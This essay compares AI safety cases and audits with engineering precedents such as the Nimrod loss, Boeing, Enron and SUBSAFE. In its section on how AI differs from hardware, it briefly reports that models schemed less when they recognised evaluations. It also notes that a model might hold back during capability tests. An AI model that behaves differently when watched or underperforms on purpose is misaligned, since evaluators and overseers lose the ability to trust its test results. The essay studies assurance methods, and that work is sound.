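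### Assessors who depend on the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws its main warnings about assessors who depend on the companies they assess from Boeing and Enron. Boeing certified 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing a very large client if it audited honestly.

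Outside assessors of AI also have reasons to please developers. They usually get days or a few weeks with a model, under confidential contracts, and need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next one. Some of the coauthors work for such assessors, which gives them firsthand knowledge but also a reason to favor more auditing.

An assessment can be correct even when the assessor is not independent. American aviation had an excellent safety record for decades while manufacturers did much of their own certification. But airlines had millions of flights that would reveal mistakes. Readers of an AI company's assurance have no such check, so they have more reason to care who made the assessment and who could have stopped its publication.

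### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

AI developers increasingly present their assurances as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries later adopted it. Under this method, a company can choose its own safety measures but must explain why they are sufficient.

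In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The design had placed fuel pipes close to the duct for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft, meant to find such dangers, the year before the fire.

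Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work, which should have tested that assumption, became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left open more than 40 percent of the hazards it had identified and left more than 30 percent unclassified, and the Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser accepted the result.

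In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who study safety assurance at the University of York, fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm what their writers already believe. They find that AI researchers have borrowed the name, diagrams and structured argument of engineering safety cases, but have mostly left out the work that should come first. Engineers start looking for hazards while a system is still a design. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, record who accepted the remaining risk, and keep updating the case until the system is taken out of service.

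AI safety cases usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. In one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results support it. Feakins and his coauthors object that nobody considers an aircraft safe just because it did not crash during testing.

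Feakins and colleagues make a convincing criticism of the published templates, but following the older method more closely might not be enough. The Nimrod's safety case came from an established aircraft manufacturer and had an outside adviser. Early design decisions are also harder to use as evidence that an AI system is safe. An engineer can specify a thicker pipe and calculate how much stronger it will be, but AI developers usually cannot calculate how much safer a change in training will make a model. Feakins and colleagues give an example about weapons of mass destruction in which a developer adds one kind of safety training, then another, and accepts the remaining risk, but they do not estimate how much risk either step removes.

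Touzet and colleagues describe a deeper objection from Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who tested separately written programs for shared failures. She thinks people who set out to prove a system safe will favor evidence that it is safe, so they should try to prove it unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry and wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". Britain's defense ministry later rejected that idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

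### Where AI differs from hardware

AI developers have no failure rates like those that WASH-1400 used for pumps and valves. Training adjusts billions of a model's internal values together until its outputs fit the data. As Touzet and colleagues explain, the model is not an assembly of parts that people designed and can test separately. A fault tree for a model would therefore lack component failure rates, the inputs that reactor analysts estimated best. Whoever built the tree would still have to work out how failures combine, which was the step reactor analysts handled worst.

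AI systems also change much faster than nuclear reactors. Reactor owners made major changes over years, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers sometimes change a model while outsiders are still testing it.

The most unusual difference is that a model, unlike most engineered equipment, may recognize a test and behave differently during it. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming in tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But models also schemed less when they thought they were being evaluated, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Engineering has one close precedent. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, which researchers exposed by measuring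 emissions on the road. However, people designed that deception deliberately, and emissions are easier to measure than a model's intentions.

Other differences make AI easier to assess. Testers can copy a model and run it thousands of times from the same starting point, which nobody could do with a space shuttle. If 10,000 runs produce no failure, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 3 in 10,000.

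Developers can also argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, even without safeguards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument and examines one about cyberattacks. Testers can check such an argument by giving the model the tasks that the harm would require. One success can refute the argument, and repeated failure at easier tasks supports it. NASA had no comparably direct way to check its estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle.

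Inability arguments have two weaknesses. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, since a more skilled user might get more out of it or the model might hold back. The arguments also stop working as models improve. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because they could no longer rule out the models helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer in that position must argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted, and must then defend a claim that the probability of failure is small.

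### Risk models and tolerances

Touzet and colleagues want developers to estimate the probability and size of each harm, and regulators to compare the results with limits set in advance. They reviewed five industries and found that each combines such estimates with fixed requirements.

| Industry | Fixed requirement | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive specified accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe | Estimates of core damage and its consequences |
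| Aviation | An aircraft must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
| Banking | The bank must withstand a specified market crash or recession | Value-at-risk and expected shortfall |
| Cybersecurity | Scores for the severity of known weaknesses | Simulations of financial losses |
| US Navy submarines | Tests and records must show that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

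Nuclear power and aviation became much safer, but their safety records do not show how much of the improvement came from risk models and how much from better equipment or training. The inputs to an AI risk model would come largely from expert judgment. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity specialists saw which tasks an AI model could solve and then estimated an attacker's chance of completing one step of an attack. This is better than asking directly for the probability of a catastrophe, but the experts could still be overconfident.

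Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. MIRI's reliability engineer says that a well-run American refinery accepts, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. The engineer compared this with a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The comparison is crude, since the survey asked about a whole field instead of one plant in one year, and the experts had no record to draw on. But even if they overestimated the risk a thousandfold, the chance of killing everyone would still be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 10,000.

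### Confidence, audits, reporting and margins

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They took a small piece of the cyberattack argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3 percent:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

If a safety argument had seven components and we were only 95 percent confident in each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 70 percent. An argument with 50 components would need about 99.9 percent confidence in each to reach 95 percent overall. This calculation assumes that the components are independent, and separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence. Barrett and colleagues found the calculation useful for locating weak points but doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence, especially about future events. Even a remaining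 5 percent doubt would be far too large to support a claim that a catastrophe had a 1 in a million chance.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't pay them and others recheck their work. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Rechecking was possible because pollution is measurable. An auditor of an AI system could similarly check whether a filter is running, but not whether the chance of catastrophe is really "low".

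Brundage and colleagues do not choose a method of paying auditors, because they found little evidence on the alternatives. They propose four levels of audit. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, and they acknowledge that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud.

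Barkett and colleagues also recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reports, like those that American pilots and air traffic controllers send to NASA. They offer no evidence of how well this would work for AI. A clearer account of the Davis-Besse reactor incident might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, which gives the idea some support. However, voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, and people can report only what they notice.

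Margins for unknown risks have the least support. NASA's analysts could base their multipliers on the early failures of earlier rockets, but AI has no such record. Collman and colleagues ask companies to include unknown dangers in their estimates but don't work out how large the allowance should be. A company that rates its risk only as "low" also has no number to multiply. It can still leave a margin in its tests by adding safeguards when a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability, rather than waiting until it has the ability.

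### The case against numbers

The best argument against numerical estimates is that people trust them too much. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 and the executive summary of WASH-1400 both looked more certain than they were. Touzet and colleagues, who favor numerical estimates, warn that people give figures too much weight, especially when they look precise. An AI company that published a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe could create confidence that its evidence did not justify.

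Collman and colleagues reply that a number can be a guess, provided the company explains it and updates it. Others could then find the assumption they disagree with, which is difficult when the company says only that the risk is "very low". Broad ranges would avoid most of the false precision, provided the company explained what would move its estimate between ranges.

To certify a submarine, the US Navy's safety program, SUBSAFE, requires measurements, test results and records of materials. It does not use risk probabilities, because nobody can verify them. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the program began, and has not lost a certified one since. Submarine technology also improved in other ways, so the program is not the only reason for the better record.

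An AI model cannot yet pass the equivalent of a hull test, but some of its safeguards can. An auditor could have found the missing weapons filters by sending forbidden requests through every platform Anthropic used, without estimating any probabilities.
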